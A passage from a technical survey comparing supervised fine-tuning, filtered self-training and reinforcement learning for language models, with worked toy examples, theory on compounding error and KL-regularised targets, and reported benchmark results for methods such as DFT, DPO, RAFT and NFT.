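All three reach full accuracy. Training on the expert's data pushes B down even though B is correct, because the data contains no sign that a second answer would have been acceptable. More generally, Li and colleagues prove that a demonstrated token with any positive weight directly raises its own logit and lowers every competitor's.

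Filtering removes A and leaves B twice as common as C, as it was in the base model. Once the model has fitted the filtered data, all its answers are correct and further rounds change nothing.

The first policy-gradient step is 0.3 times the filtering step, but it raises B's logit by twice as much as C's. B's lead over C widens, so the next batch contains more Bs relative to Cs, which widens the lead further. If the three logits are the only parameters and the steps are tiny and exact, B goes from 2 times C's probability at the start to 5 times when accuracy is 90% and 14 times at 99%. The ratio keeps growing without limit, though ever more slowly. The rewards for B and C are equal, so the preference for B comes from the base model, and training amplifies it.

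Of all distributions with full accuracy, (0, 2/3, 1/3) is closest to the base model in KL(π ‖ π0). *RL's Razor* proves that policy gradient, with idealised updates, finds the nearest solution in this sense. Small steps on the logits end at a different distribution, so the result depends on how a developer carries out the updates, even when every sample comes from the model.

Mixing sources gives intermediate results. If half the dataset is the model's filtered responses and half is the expert's C responses, SFT moves the model toward (0, 1/3, 2/3), and B now gains probability. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* shows that training on such a mixture still fits the policy-gradient form, provided the outside responses are importance-weighted.

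### Old samples, new weights

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers often want to train on old responses. Several facts about the policy gradient then no longer hold. For example, subtracting a baseline from the reward can change the expected gradient.

Suppose the developer keeps one large batch from the model above and subtracts the average reward of 0.3 as a baseline. Samples of A get weight −0.3, and samples of B and C get +0.7. The first update is (−0.21, 0.14, 0.07), the same as the on-policy one. If the developer keeps reusing the batch, every later update is also (−0.21, 0.14, 0.07), because the weights in the batch sum to zero, which removes the model's current probabilities from the formula. B's logit rises steadily relative to the other two, so B's probability approaches 1. Without the baseline, training on the same batch leads to probabilities of (0, 2/3, 1/3). The baseline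 therefore changes where training on a fixed batch ends, even though it makes no difference on average to an on-policy step. Le Roux and colleagues prove more generally that, on fixed samples, a positive baseline adds a term that pushes the model away from the distribution the samples came from.

Negative weights cause a further problem. When A has a negative weight, the objective on the frozen batch includes a term proportional to −log π(A). This term rises by the same amount each time A's probability halves, so the objective has no maximum. On-policy training avoids this because the model samples A less often as its probability falls, whereas a frozen batch continues to include it. Le Roux and colleagues found that naively reusing negatively weighted responses badly damages a model's accuracy as training becomes more off-policy.

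Weighting each old response by its importance ratio corrects the average. But the ratio varies greatly for long responses. It also shrinks towards zero for good responses to which the model currently assigns low probability, so the model learns them slowly.

Le Roux and colleagues therefore treat good and bad responses differently. A response with a positive reward keeps its full weight, as in SFT. A response with a negative reward is weighted by the importance ratio, capped at 1, so its influence fades as the model stops producing it. The update no longer follows an unbiased gradient of expected reward, but it lets the model keep learning from good responses without further penalizing bad ones it has already stopped producing.

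### SFT as reinforcement learning with an implicit reward

*On the Generalization of SFT* rewrites SFT as an on-policy gradient in which the demonstration's weight, 1/π(d | x), acts as an implicit reward that grows as the demonstration becomes less likely. The paper attributes SFT's poor generalisation to this weight, arguing that very large rewards make training unstable and cause the model to overfit rare matches. *GFT* (2026) similarly describes SFT as a degenerate form of reinforcement learning with an extremely sparse reward and high variance.

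The variance part of this diagnosis doesn't really describe SFT, because the dataset supplies the demonstration every time, with weight 1. The variance would be enormous if we estimated the SFT gradient by sampling from the model, since a demonstration with probability 0.001 would turn up about once in a thousand draws, with a weight of 1,000. Li and colleagues show formally that the factor 1/π cancels against the probability of drawing the sample, and that the gradient on the logits stays bounded. SFT does still take much larger steps than the policy gradient towards text to which the model assigns low probability.

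As a remedy, *On the Generalization of SFT* proposes dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies the SFT loss by the model's probability of the demonstration, treated as a constant, to cancel the 1/π. The identity requires applying this weight to whole responses, but the probability of a whole response is so small that the updates almost vanish. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.92% on five benchmarks before this training and 15.75% after it. The version that works weights each token's loss by that token's probability, although the identity that inspired the method doesn't justify this change. It scored 31.58%, compared with 18.01% for SFT on the same 100,000 problems.

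Since π∇log π = ∇π, token-level DFT maximises the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities, whereas SFT maximises the sum of their logarithms. The sum of probabilities is the number of tokens the model would be expected to match if it drew one at each point in the demonstration. If demonstrators continue a sentence with one word 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, SFT converges to those proportions. DFT converges to the more common word alone, since always guessing it gives the most matches. DFT therefore sharpens the model's distribution much as a policy gradient would, even though the model never generates anything during this training. When the weights depend on the model, the effective training target can change as the model does, even if the dataset is fixed.

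Other methods weight the same demonstrations differently. Li and colleagues compared several of these methods by their average score on the five mathematical benchmarks. Their SFT run used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

| Method | Weight on a demonstrated token | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA | 1 | 15.47 | 20.00 |
| EAFT | Higher where the model is uncertain about the next token | 14.40 | 19.75 |
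| ProFit | 1 above a probability threshold, 0 below it | 26.92 | 32.67 |
| TALR | Falls as the token's loss rises, down to a floor | 28.15 | 33.89 |
| DFT | The token's probability | 32.81 | 34.66 |

The three methods that directly reduce the weight of unlikely tokens all gain a lot, but weighting by uncertainty doesn't help. DFT's advantage also held when averaged over three random seeds on the smaller model, where it scored 32.31 against 15.41 for SFT.

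These gains depend on the model already being good at the task. *On the Generalization of SFT* reports that, on factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62% and DFT lowered it to 30.14%. The model assigns low probability to the tokens of a fact it hasn't learned, and DFT gives those tokens almost no weight. On programming tasks, Li and colleagues measured 45.72% for Qwen3-4B-Base after SFT and 40.04% after DFT, compared with 39.70% before fine-tuning.

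Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, explain why the signal disappears. Giving a token a weight w between 0 and 1 is equivalent to training towards a mixture of w parts the demonstrated token and 1 − w parts the model's current distribution. If the expert writes C and the model gives C a probability of 0.1, DFT's target for (A, B, C) is (0.63, 0.18, 0.19), which is close to the model's current distribution. A low probability can mean that the demonstration is odd or that the model has something to learn, and the weight cannot distinguish these cases. The target for B, the other correct answer, is also still lower than its current 0.2, so reweighting slows the fall in its probability but doesn't reverse it.

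Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that DFT can also create a feedback loop. It gives larger weights to demonstrations that are already likely under the model, which makes them likelier still, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. After training on 10,000 medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 33.37% with SFT and 29.19% with DFT, against 31.38% for the base model. Adding a small KL penalty for moving away from the base model raised DFT to 42.03%. The penalty alone doesn't explain this gain, because SFT with a KL penalty reached only 30.95%. With 100,000 examples, plain DFT outperformed SFT, at 38.06% to 35.71%, so medical data doesn't always make DFT unstable.

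DFT also works with the model's own samples. In one experiment in *On the Generalization of SFT*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B generated four responses to each of 100,000 problems, and a checker kept the roughly 140,000 correct ones. Filtered self-training on these averaged 23.97%, while DFT averaged 35.43%, slightly above GRPO's 32.00%. The experiment used one small model, and the GRPO run used only four responses per prompt, so it is weak evidence that DFT beats reinforcement learning. It is better evidence that the weighting matters a good deal when the source of the samples stays the same.

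When a model is trained on demonstrations, the text it reads before each prediction comes from the demonstrator, as Li and colleagues stress. Rewriting SFT in on-policy form does not change this, and neither does any choice of weights. If a demonstration for 5 + 2 × 3 begins with 2 × 3 = 6, training corrects a model inclined to start with 5 + 2 = 7, but does not teach it what to do once it has written the 7.

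### A KL penalty gives reinforcement learning a fixed target

Many reinforcement learning runs subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

objective = E over y from π of [ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π0)

This changes where training ends, not just how fast it gets there. Define a new distribution by multiplying the base model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

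where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Then r = β × (log π* − log π0 + log Z). Substituting this into the objective makes the π0 terms cancel and leaves

objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the model being trained, so maximising the objective means minimising the divergence from π*. The optimum is unique because that divergence is zero only when π equals π*, as a short proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) interprets π0 as a prior, the reward as evidence, and π* as the posterior. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) distinguishes the penalty, which measures distance from π0, from training as a whole, which reduces distance from π*.

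In the example with two correct answers, the target is:

| β | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

B stays twice as likely as C at every β, because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. The penalty therefore removes the plain policy gradient's drift towards B. As β approaches 0, the target approaches the result of filtering and refitting. If β is 0 from the start, moving probability between B and C doesn't change the objective, so their final split depends on the path of training.

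A developer could aim at the same target without on-policy sampling, by drawing responses from π0, weighting them by exp(r/β) and running SFT. This minimises forward KL to π* instead of reverse KL. Both are minimised at π*, so a flexible enough model trained to completion ends there whatever the source of its samples. (DPO also uses the formula for π*, to train directly on preference pairs.) The blog post *Supervised learning and reinforcement learning are the same objective* (hsaghir, 2026) bases the claim in its title on this equivalence, though it concedes that the equivalence fails for expected reward alone.

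Even with a penalty, π* may be a poor guide to what a run will produce, because it is the best policy under the objective and a finite number of samples may not reach it. With the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, and a plain reward of 0 or 1 in place of its learned reward, π* raises the probability of a correct response relative to a wrong one by a factor of exp(25), about 72 billion. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, π* solves it almost every time. But a run that samples 64 responses has less than one chance in 10,000 of sampling a correct one, and without one it gets no reward to learn from.

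Repeated reweighting has the same form. After k rounds with reward R, the model's distribution is proportional to π0 × Rᵏ = π0 × exp(k log R), which is the target for a reward of log R with β = 1/k. The five rounds that took two answers from equally likely to a ratio of 32 to 1 therefore correspond to β = 0.2. Because fewer rounds mean a larger β, stopping earlier has the same effect as a stronger penalty.

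## Theorems on when a model's own samples should help

Imitation-learning theory, much of it developed for robots and self-driving cars, predicts that a model trained only on demonstrations may do badly on long tasks, because its mistakes lead it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover. Later theorems about language models predict that, under certain conditions, training on the model's own samples is no better than fitting the original data. Real training only partly meets either set of assumptions.

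### Compounding error

Suppose a model copies a demonstrator over T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. At the states the demonstrator visits, the model picks a different action with average probability ε. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

cost of the model ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

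One factor of T comes from the chance of making a mistake, which is at most Tε. The other comes from the number of steps left after a mistake, because the model may then be in a state unlike any in its training data and incur the full cost at each one. With ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 10 over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the bound is 1,000, the highest cost possible.

For text, suppose each token has a 0.1% chance of being one that the demonstrator would never write, and that these errors are independent. The chance of no error in 1,000 tokens is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of responses of that length contain at least one error. For 100-token responses, about 10% do. In training, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's earlier tokens, but in use it predicts from its own, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias.

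Leaving the path need not do much harm, but it can. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each output from the one before. Its expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹] / (4ε) + 1/2

This happens in a chain of yes-or-no outputs where one mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake flips them back. With ε = 0.001, the program gets an average of about 5 outputs wrong in a chain of 100 and about 284 in a chain of 1,000. If it always received the correct previous output, as it does in training, it would average one wrong output in 1,000.

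Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) to avoid this. The model first trains on ordinary demonstrations. It then acts by itself, and the expert labels each state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the model on everything collected so far, and repeats. After enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

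cost of the model ≤ cost of the demonstrator + uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only linearly with T. If a wrong action ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

The two values of ε measure different errors. DAgger's ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states that the successive models visited, which may be harder to fit than the demonstrator's states alone. DAgger also needs an expert who can say what to do after any mistake. On-policy distillation has a close substitute, since a teacher model scores every token the student writes. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only a score and no such expert, so the linear bound does not apply to it directly.

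### Cloning without a length penalty

The quadratic bound treats ε as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) examines how small the error becomes when the model trains with the log loss, the loss SFT uses, and finds that the penalty for length can disappear.

Suppose a demonstrator always writes the same response to a given prompt, and let ρ be the probability that the model's response differs from it anywhere. The two texts are identical up to the first difference, so that point can be found by following either one. The demonstrations therefore contain the information needed to estimate ρ. If the total reward for a response lies between 0 and R, a difference lowers the reward by at most R, however early it occurs, so the expected loss of reward is at most R × ρ.

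The log loss is suited to this because it adds up over the tokens to −log π(d | x), which depends on the probability of the whole response. With n demonstrations and a finite set of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's, Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

reward of the demonstrator − reward of the model ≤ 8R × log(2 × number of candidates / δ) / n

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.01 and R = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.015. The length of the response does not appear in it. (A real network has far more than a million possible settings, so the number is only an illustration.)

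This is consistent with the 63% calculation, which held the error per token fixed at 0.1%. A longer demonstration has more tokens that can distinguish a wrong policy from the right one, so the error per token can fall as responses get longer. In the example, a 1.5% chance of a departure somewhere in 1,000 tokens is an error rate of about 0.0015% per token.

The result requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. With separate parameters for each step, there is more to learn as the task gets longer, and a factor of the length returns. R stays at 1 if each response gets one score, but if every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R grows with the length, so the loss grows linearly. Foster and colleagues prove that in this last case no algorithm can improve on linear growth for every class of policies, even if it can query the expert and a single mistake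 lowers the total reward by at most 1.

When a demonstrator's responses vary, as people's do, the guarantee has an extra term that shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving the term takes four times as many. This term depends on how much the demonstrator's *reward* varies. If the demonstrator is right 98% of the time, the variance of the reward is at most 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02. The variance is zero if the demonstrator is always right, even if the wording differs between answers. If each response gets a single score, the guarantee still does not depend on response length in either case.

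The most doubtful assumption is that the candidates include the demonstrator's policy. A small model copying a large one, or copying a person who looked something up, may be unable to match every token. If its error can never fall below 0.1% per token, longer demonstrations will not help, and the 63% figure still applies. Foster and colleagues show that when this mismatch is measured per step, cloning with a plain error count can again incur a penalty that grows with length. They also prove a guarantee without this penalty, but it assumes that some candidate is close to the demonstrator over whole responses, which is harder to satisfy when responses are long.

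In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the model had the same architecture as the expert, so it could in principle match the expert. On a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, longer tasks did not noticeably increase the loss of normalised reward. On a text task that required closing brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length. They attribute this to the expert becoming more complex, and the expert network's weights did grow with length on this task. The explanation is reasonable, but the bracket task is also the closest to what language models do.

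### Whether a text generator can recover

Training a model on its own mistakes helps only if it can recover from them. A car that drifts towards the kerb can steer away, but a language model can only append tokens. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, therefore doubt that the usual argument for interaction applies to language models unless they gain some means of backtracking.

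That seems too strong for problems with a checked final answer. A model that has written 5 + 2 = 7 can then write that the multiplication should come first, and a verifier that checks only the final answer will give full reward. The mistake adds only a few tokens, so in DAgger's terms u is small. The model cannot learn this correction from demonstrations without the mistake, but its own samples sometimes include the correction. In a short summary that someone judges as a whole, a false sentence remains part of what is judged, and the model has little room to retract it. Swamy and colleagues ran their experiments on summaries of at most 53 tokens, where their doubt is much more convincing.

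Foster and colleagues give another reason why interaction might help, unrelated to length. In a two-step task they constructed, the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. Cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the pattern. DAgger can get the first step wrong, learn the correction and match the expert's reward after a few episodes. Something similar could happen with a proof that has many possible openings, if it is simple to finish from any of them.

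### When online and offline training have the same optimum

Swamy and colleagues mainly study training on preferences. The data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a reward r and that people prefer the first response with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r₁ − r₂]))

so a difference of 1 in reward means a 73% chance of being preferred. Offline training, such as DPO, fits the policy directly to the pairs. Online training fits a reward model to them, samples new responses from the policy, and uses the reward model to score those.

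To compare the two procedures, Swamy and colleagues treat a policy as a reward model whose reward for a response is log π(y | x). They assume that the separate reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policies, and that both fits reach their exact optimum. They also assume that reinforcement learning maximises expected reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its responses are. Under these assumptions, the two procedures return the same policies for any dataset of pairs, however small.

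The proof relies on both procedures beginning by maximising the same likelihood over the same set of functions. The best reward function found online is therefore log π̂, where π̂ is the best policy found offline. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the optimal policy for a reward r is proportional to exp(r), which here is exp(log π̂) = π̂.

For example, if people prefer summary A to summary B in two out of three comparisons, the fitted rewards differ by log 2. Online training then makes A twice as likely as B, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. Offline training gives the same probabilities by fitting log π(A) − log π(B) = log 2 directly.

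A second version of the theorem replaces the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a reference model, and the offline method is then DPO. The proof uses the formula for π* from the previous section and also assumes that the network can represent the best possible policy. If the reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, both methods end at 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.

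Swamy and colleagues also prove a result about demonstrations, for a version of an algorithm called SPIN (self-play fine-tuning). SPIN treats each demonstration as the better response in a pair and the model's own sample as the worse one. With a linear loss, its gradient is

E over d from the demonstrations of [∇log π(d | x)] − E over y from π of [∇log π(y | x)]

The second term is zero because it gives all of the model's own samples the same weight. This leaves exactly the SFT gradient, however expressive the model is. The model samples its own mistakes at every step but learns nothing from them on average, because the training labels every sample "worse" whether it is good or bad. DPO's logistic loss gives different pairs different weights, so the second term is generally not zero.

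### What own samples can add to the preferences

The equivalence theorems require an exact match between policies and reward models. A more general argument uses the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. In online preference training, people's preferences determine the labelled pairs, the pairs determine the reward model, and the reward model determines the scores on the new samples. Each step can lose information about what people prefer but cannot add any.

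The summarisation dataset that Swamy and colleagues used has about 92,900 training pairs. Sampling 25 summaries for each prompt produces about 2.3 million scored summaries but adds no new human judgements. The sampling isn't necessary in principle, because with unlimited computing power one could calculate the optimal policy directly from the reward model.

The argument does not settle whether a network trained by gradient descent can extract the information it already has. Swamy and colleagues compare this to Sudoku, where filling in more squares makes the puzzle easier to solve even if the original squares already determine the solution.

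### The summarisation experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction by training Pythia models to summarise forum posts. They used DPO's loss and the same hyperparameters for offline and online training. They trained the reward model from the same SFT checkpoint and on the same pairs as the policy, adding only a linear layer. For online training, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair.

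The revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to a human-written one, over three training seeds:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

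Online training does better by about six points when both methods start from the SFT model and take the same number of steps. Under the theorem, this gap should be zero. The training was only loosely "online", because the samples all came from the starting model in one batch and only the first training step was strictly on-policy. The result shows a benefit from scored samples that the model itself produced, but it doesn't test whether new samples need to be drawn as the model changes.

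One of several existing explanations for the gap is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to its reference model on responses that the dataset doesn't cover. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but the gap remained when they used the same regulariser in both methods. They also cite earlier work in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

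If the extra samples help by making optimisation easier, as the Sudoku comparison suggests, adding more should help further. When Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the online data by adding prompts from the SFT dataset, the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% on the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% on the larger one. This is evidence against a steady benefit from extra samples, though the benefit may already have reached its limit with the original prompts.

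Another suggestion is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. To test it, Swamy and colleagues built a narrow dataset from the SFT model's summaries and had GPT-4o choose the winners. Offline DPO reached 56.8%, online training from the SFT model 58.8%, and online training from the DPO model 65.2%. A further online round therefore still gave an advantage with the narrower data.

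In the same experiment, offline DPO scored 49.7% when trained on summaries from many different models with the original human labels. It scored seven points higher when the pairs came from the model itself and GPT-4o labelled them. The paper doesn't settle whether the gain came from the source of the samples or from labels that suited GPT-4o, which was also the judge.

Swamy and colleagues found that separate reward models predict preferences better than policies do. On held-out pairs, the separate reward model with 1.4 billion parameters had a likelihood of 0.593, against 0.567 for a policy fitted as a reward model and 0.526 for DPO. The separate reward models were also better at picking the best of many new summaries. These results are consistent with reward models generalising better, but they don't explain why that would happen when the reward models and policies start from the same checkpoint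 and train on the same pairs.

### Checking is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that for many tasks, recognising a good response is simpler than producing one. In a maze, a reward model needs to learn only that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction.

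When a policy doubles as a reward model, its score for each token has to reflect how well the response could continue from there, so it must solve the planning problem while it learns the preferences. A separate reward model only scores the finished text and leaves the planning to reinforcement learning. If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, the separate reward model learns more from the same preference pairs, even if the two models are equally expressive.

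On this account, online training searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. Swamy and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning on the best simple reward model gives the same result as maximum likelihood restricted to those policies, provided the network can represent all of them. This holds because each such policy implies the same preference probabilities as its reward model, so choosing the best reward model also chooses the best policy. The theorem does not show that real reward models are simple, but Swamy and colleagues report indirect evidence that they are. In their experiment, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

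If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when checking an output is as hard as writing it. Swamy and colleagues tried two such cases with the smaller model. In the first, the task was to write a two-word summary, and the win rate was 21.9% after offline DPO and 23.2% after a further online round. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording follows a human reference that the model never sees. The average score was 0.354 after offline DPO and 0.352 after the online round. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was still room to improve.

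Both results fit the prediction but have other possible explanations. A two-word summary is too short for errors to compound much, so the older theory also predicts a small gap there. The ROUGE-L result is better evidence because it did not require two-word summaries. But a reward model without access to the reference may be too inaccurate to help, which would remove the advantage even if planning were hard. The explanation has survived more tests than its rivals, which is all Swamy and colleagues claim for it.

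If this is right, the benefit in these experiments comes mainly from the reward model. The model's own samples are useful only as a practical way to find a policy that scores well.

### When the checker brings new information

The data-processing argument depends on where the scores come from. The revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* notes that the reward model only fills in labels using what it learned from the original pairs, whereas a ground-truth reward provides new information. A verifier also provides new information when it runs a program against tests or compares an answer with a key that the demonstrations do not contain. The data-processing inequality still holds in that case, but the scores no longer come from the training pairs alone.

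The amount of information depends on how uncertain the outcome is. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% it carries about 0.47 bits, and at 0.1% about 0.01 bits. (With unlimited computing power, one could work out the result of a known test without sampling anything, so some of what a checker adds is really computation.)

Swamy and colleagues remark that their analysis also covers a reward model trained on pass-or-fail labels. Once collected, those labels are another fixed dataset, whereas calling the checker on every new response keeps adding data. Calling the checker also removes the need to learn a reward model, so when checking is easy, its advantage over writing a response is available from the start.

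New scores would add information no matter who wrote the responses, but the model's own responses contain its mistakes far more often than the demonstrator's do. In the 5 + 2 × 3 example from the first section, the wrong answer 21 would appear in about thirty of fifty responses from the model and about one of fifty from the demonstrator. This advantage disappears on problems that the model never solves, where every score is zero.

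Foster and colleagues prove that scores for actions can be useless unless the learner interacts with the environment. In another two-step construction, the expert's behaviour is complicated but the value of each action is easy to learn. A learner that receives these values at the states it reaches itself can match the expert's reward after a few episodes. Adding the same values to the expert's trajectories doesn't help, and the number of demonstrations needed grows with the complexity of the expert. The feedback covers every available action at each state, far more than a verifier provides when it gives one number for a finished response.

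## Experiments that keep the model's own samples and change the weights

Several groups have kept the model's own samples and varied the weights, by leaving out the correct or the wrong responses, by using false rewards, or by having a teacher score every token. These experiments help show how much of the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning comes from the weights rather than the source of the samples. The weights must matter somewhat, because giving every response the same weight produces an average update of zero.

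### Same average update, different noise

Filtered self-training gives correct responses a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0. A developer could instead give correct responses 0 and wrong ones −1. This subtracts a baseline of 1 from every weight, so rewarding successes and punishing failures push the model in the same direction on average.

The noise is different, as the table shows for a question with three possible answers. It gives the variance of a single-sample update, summed over the three logits. The model splits its correct answers evenly between two forms in the 95% column, and its wrong answers evenly between two in the 5% column.

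| Weight if correct, if wrong | 95% accuracy | 5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.475 | 0.064 |
| 0, −1 | 0.064 | 0.475 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| Reward minus average reward | 0.059 | 0.059 |

All four rows have the same average update. Training on correct answers alone is noisy when the model usually succeeds, because nearly every sample raises the probability of one correct answer at the expense of the other. When the model usually fails, training on wrong answers alone is also noisy. Since the schemes optimise the same objective, any lasting difference between them must come from how a run handles finite batches, including noise, clipping and repeated steps on the same samples.

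### Correct answers only

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each of 1,024 prompts. Their RAFT is filtered self-training with fresh samples every round, and RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratios and clipping. Their Reinforce also uses the ratios and clipping, but gives wrong responses a weight of −1. The scores are average accuracy on three benchmarks:

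| Method | Weights | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 1, 0 | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 1, 0, with clipping | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce | 1, −1, with clipping | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Learned advantage | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Group-normalised | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 1, −1, only on prompts with mixed results | 56.4 | 28.5 |

The cleanest comparison is between RAFT++ and Reinforce, where the negative weights lowered the score by 2.2 points on Qwen and 3.4 on Llama. GRPO, which also has negative weights, beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 and 0.8 points, differences that could easily be chance.

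Xiong and colleagues traced the harm to prompts on which all four responses were wrong. Every response then gets −1, so the weights carry no information about which was better, and the update pushes the model away from whichever wrong answers it sampled. On Llama, dropping these prompts improved the training reward the most, while dropping all-correct prompts or dividing by the standard deviation did little. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it gives no weight to prompts whose responses all score the same. Their result for subtracting the average reward doesn't fit this conclusion very well. That variant also gives all-wrong prompts a weight of zero, yet it didn't improve the training reward and moved the model further from where it started.

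RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds and then slowed down. By then its entropy had dropped sharply, and Xiong and colleagues think the model was no longer trying enough different solutions. Negative weights help to prevent this, and so does raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets rare tokens gain more probability from each batch. On Llama, the higher limit kept the entropy of RAFT++ steadier and improved the later part of its training without any negative weights.

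### Learning from mistakes by maximum likelihood

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a way to use wrong answers in supervised learning. (The name stands for negative-aware fine-tuning.) Let r be the fraction of the model's responses to a question that are correct. The distribution that produced the samples is then a mixture:

π_old = r × π⁺ + (1 − r) × π⁻

Here π⁺ is the distribution of the correct responses and π⁻ that of the wrong ones. Filtered self-training fits the new model π to π⁺. If it succeeds, one can also recover the distribution of mistakes from the model:

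π⁻ = (π_old − r × π) / (1 − r)

NFT uses maximum likelihood to simultaneously fit π to the correct responses and the right-hand side of this formula to the wrong ones. If the model answers A, B or C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and only C is correct, r is 0.1, and A and B make up 7/9 and 2/9 of the mistakes. The formula gives those fractions when π(A) and π(B) are zero, so the model learns to avoid A and B by fitting how often they occur among its errors.

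With unlimited data, the best solution is π⁺ whether one trains on the correct responses, the wrong ones or both, so including the wrong responses changes only the individual steps towards it. At the first step, differentiating the loss gives a correct response a weight of 1 and a wrong one −r/(1 − r). If 2 of 8 responses are correct, these weights are 1 and −1/3. Chen and colleagues also multiply both by √((1 − r)/r) to emphasise hard questions, which gives 1.73 and −0.58, the same weights as in GRPO. They prove that their method's gradient equals GRPO's as long as training is strictly on-policy, even though the method is supervised and its derivation doesn't mention maximising reward.

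They tested it on two Qwen models, with about 5,000 gradient steps each. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and DAPO is a refined version of GRPO:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Filtered self-training | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| GRPO | 49.5 | not reported |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

On the 32B model, filtered self-training gained 23.2 points, nearly 80% of NFT's 29.6-point gain. Its entropy fell during training, while entropy rose for NFT and DAPO. Using wrong answers added 3.4 points on the smaller model and 6.4 on the larger one, and Chen and colleagues suggest that mistakes become more important as models grow. Two models are limited evidence for that trend, and one of them was already a mathematics specialist. Some of the advantage may also come from details such as clipping, since Xiong and colleagues'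 plain RAFT trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on Qwen, while RAFT++ trailed it by only 0.2.

NFT has a setting that limits the penalty on a wrong answer whose probability is rising. Chen and colleagues also found that relaxing this limit too far, which makes the penalty harsher, reduced performance.

### Wrong answers only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight responses to each. One run used only the correct responses, and another used only the wrong ones, with a weight of −1. They measured pass@k, the percentage of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether the model can still find a solution at all.

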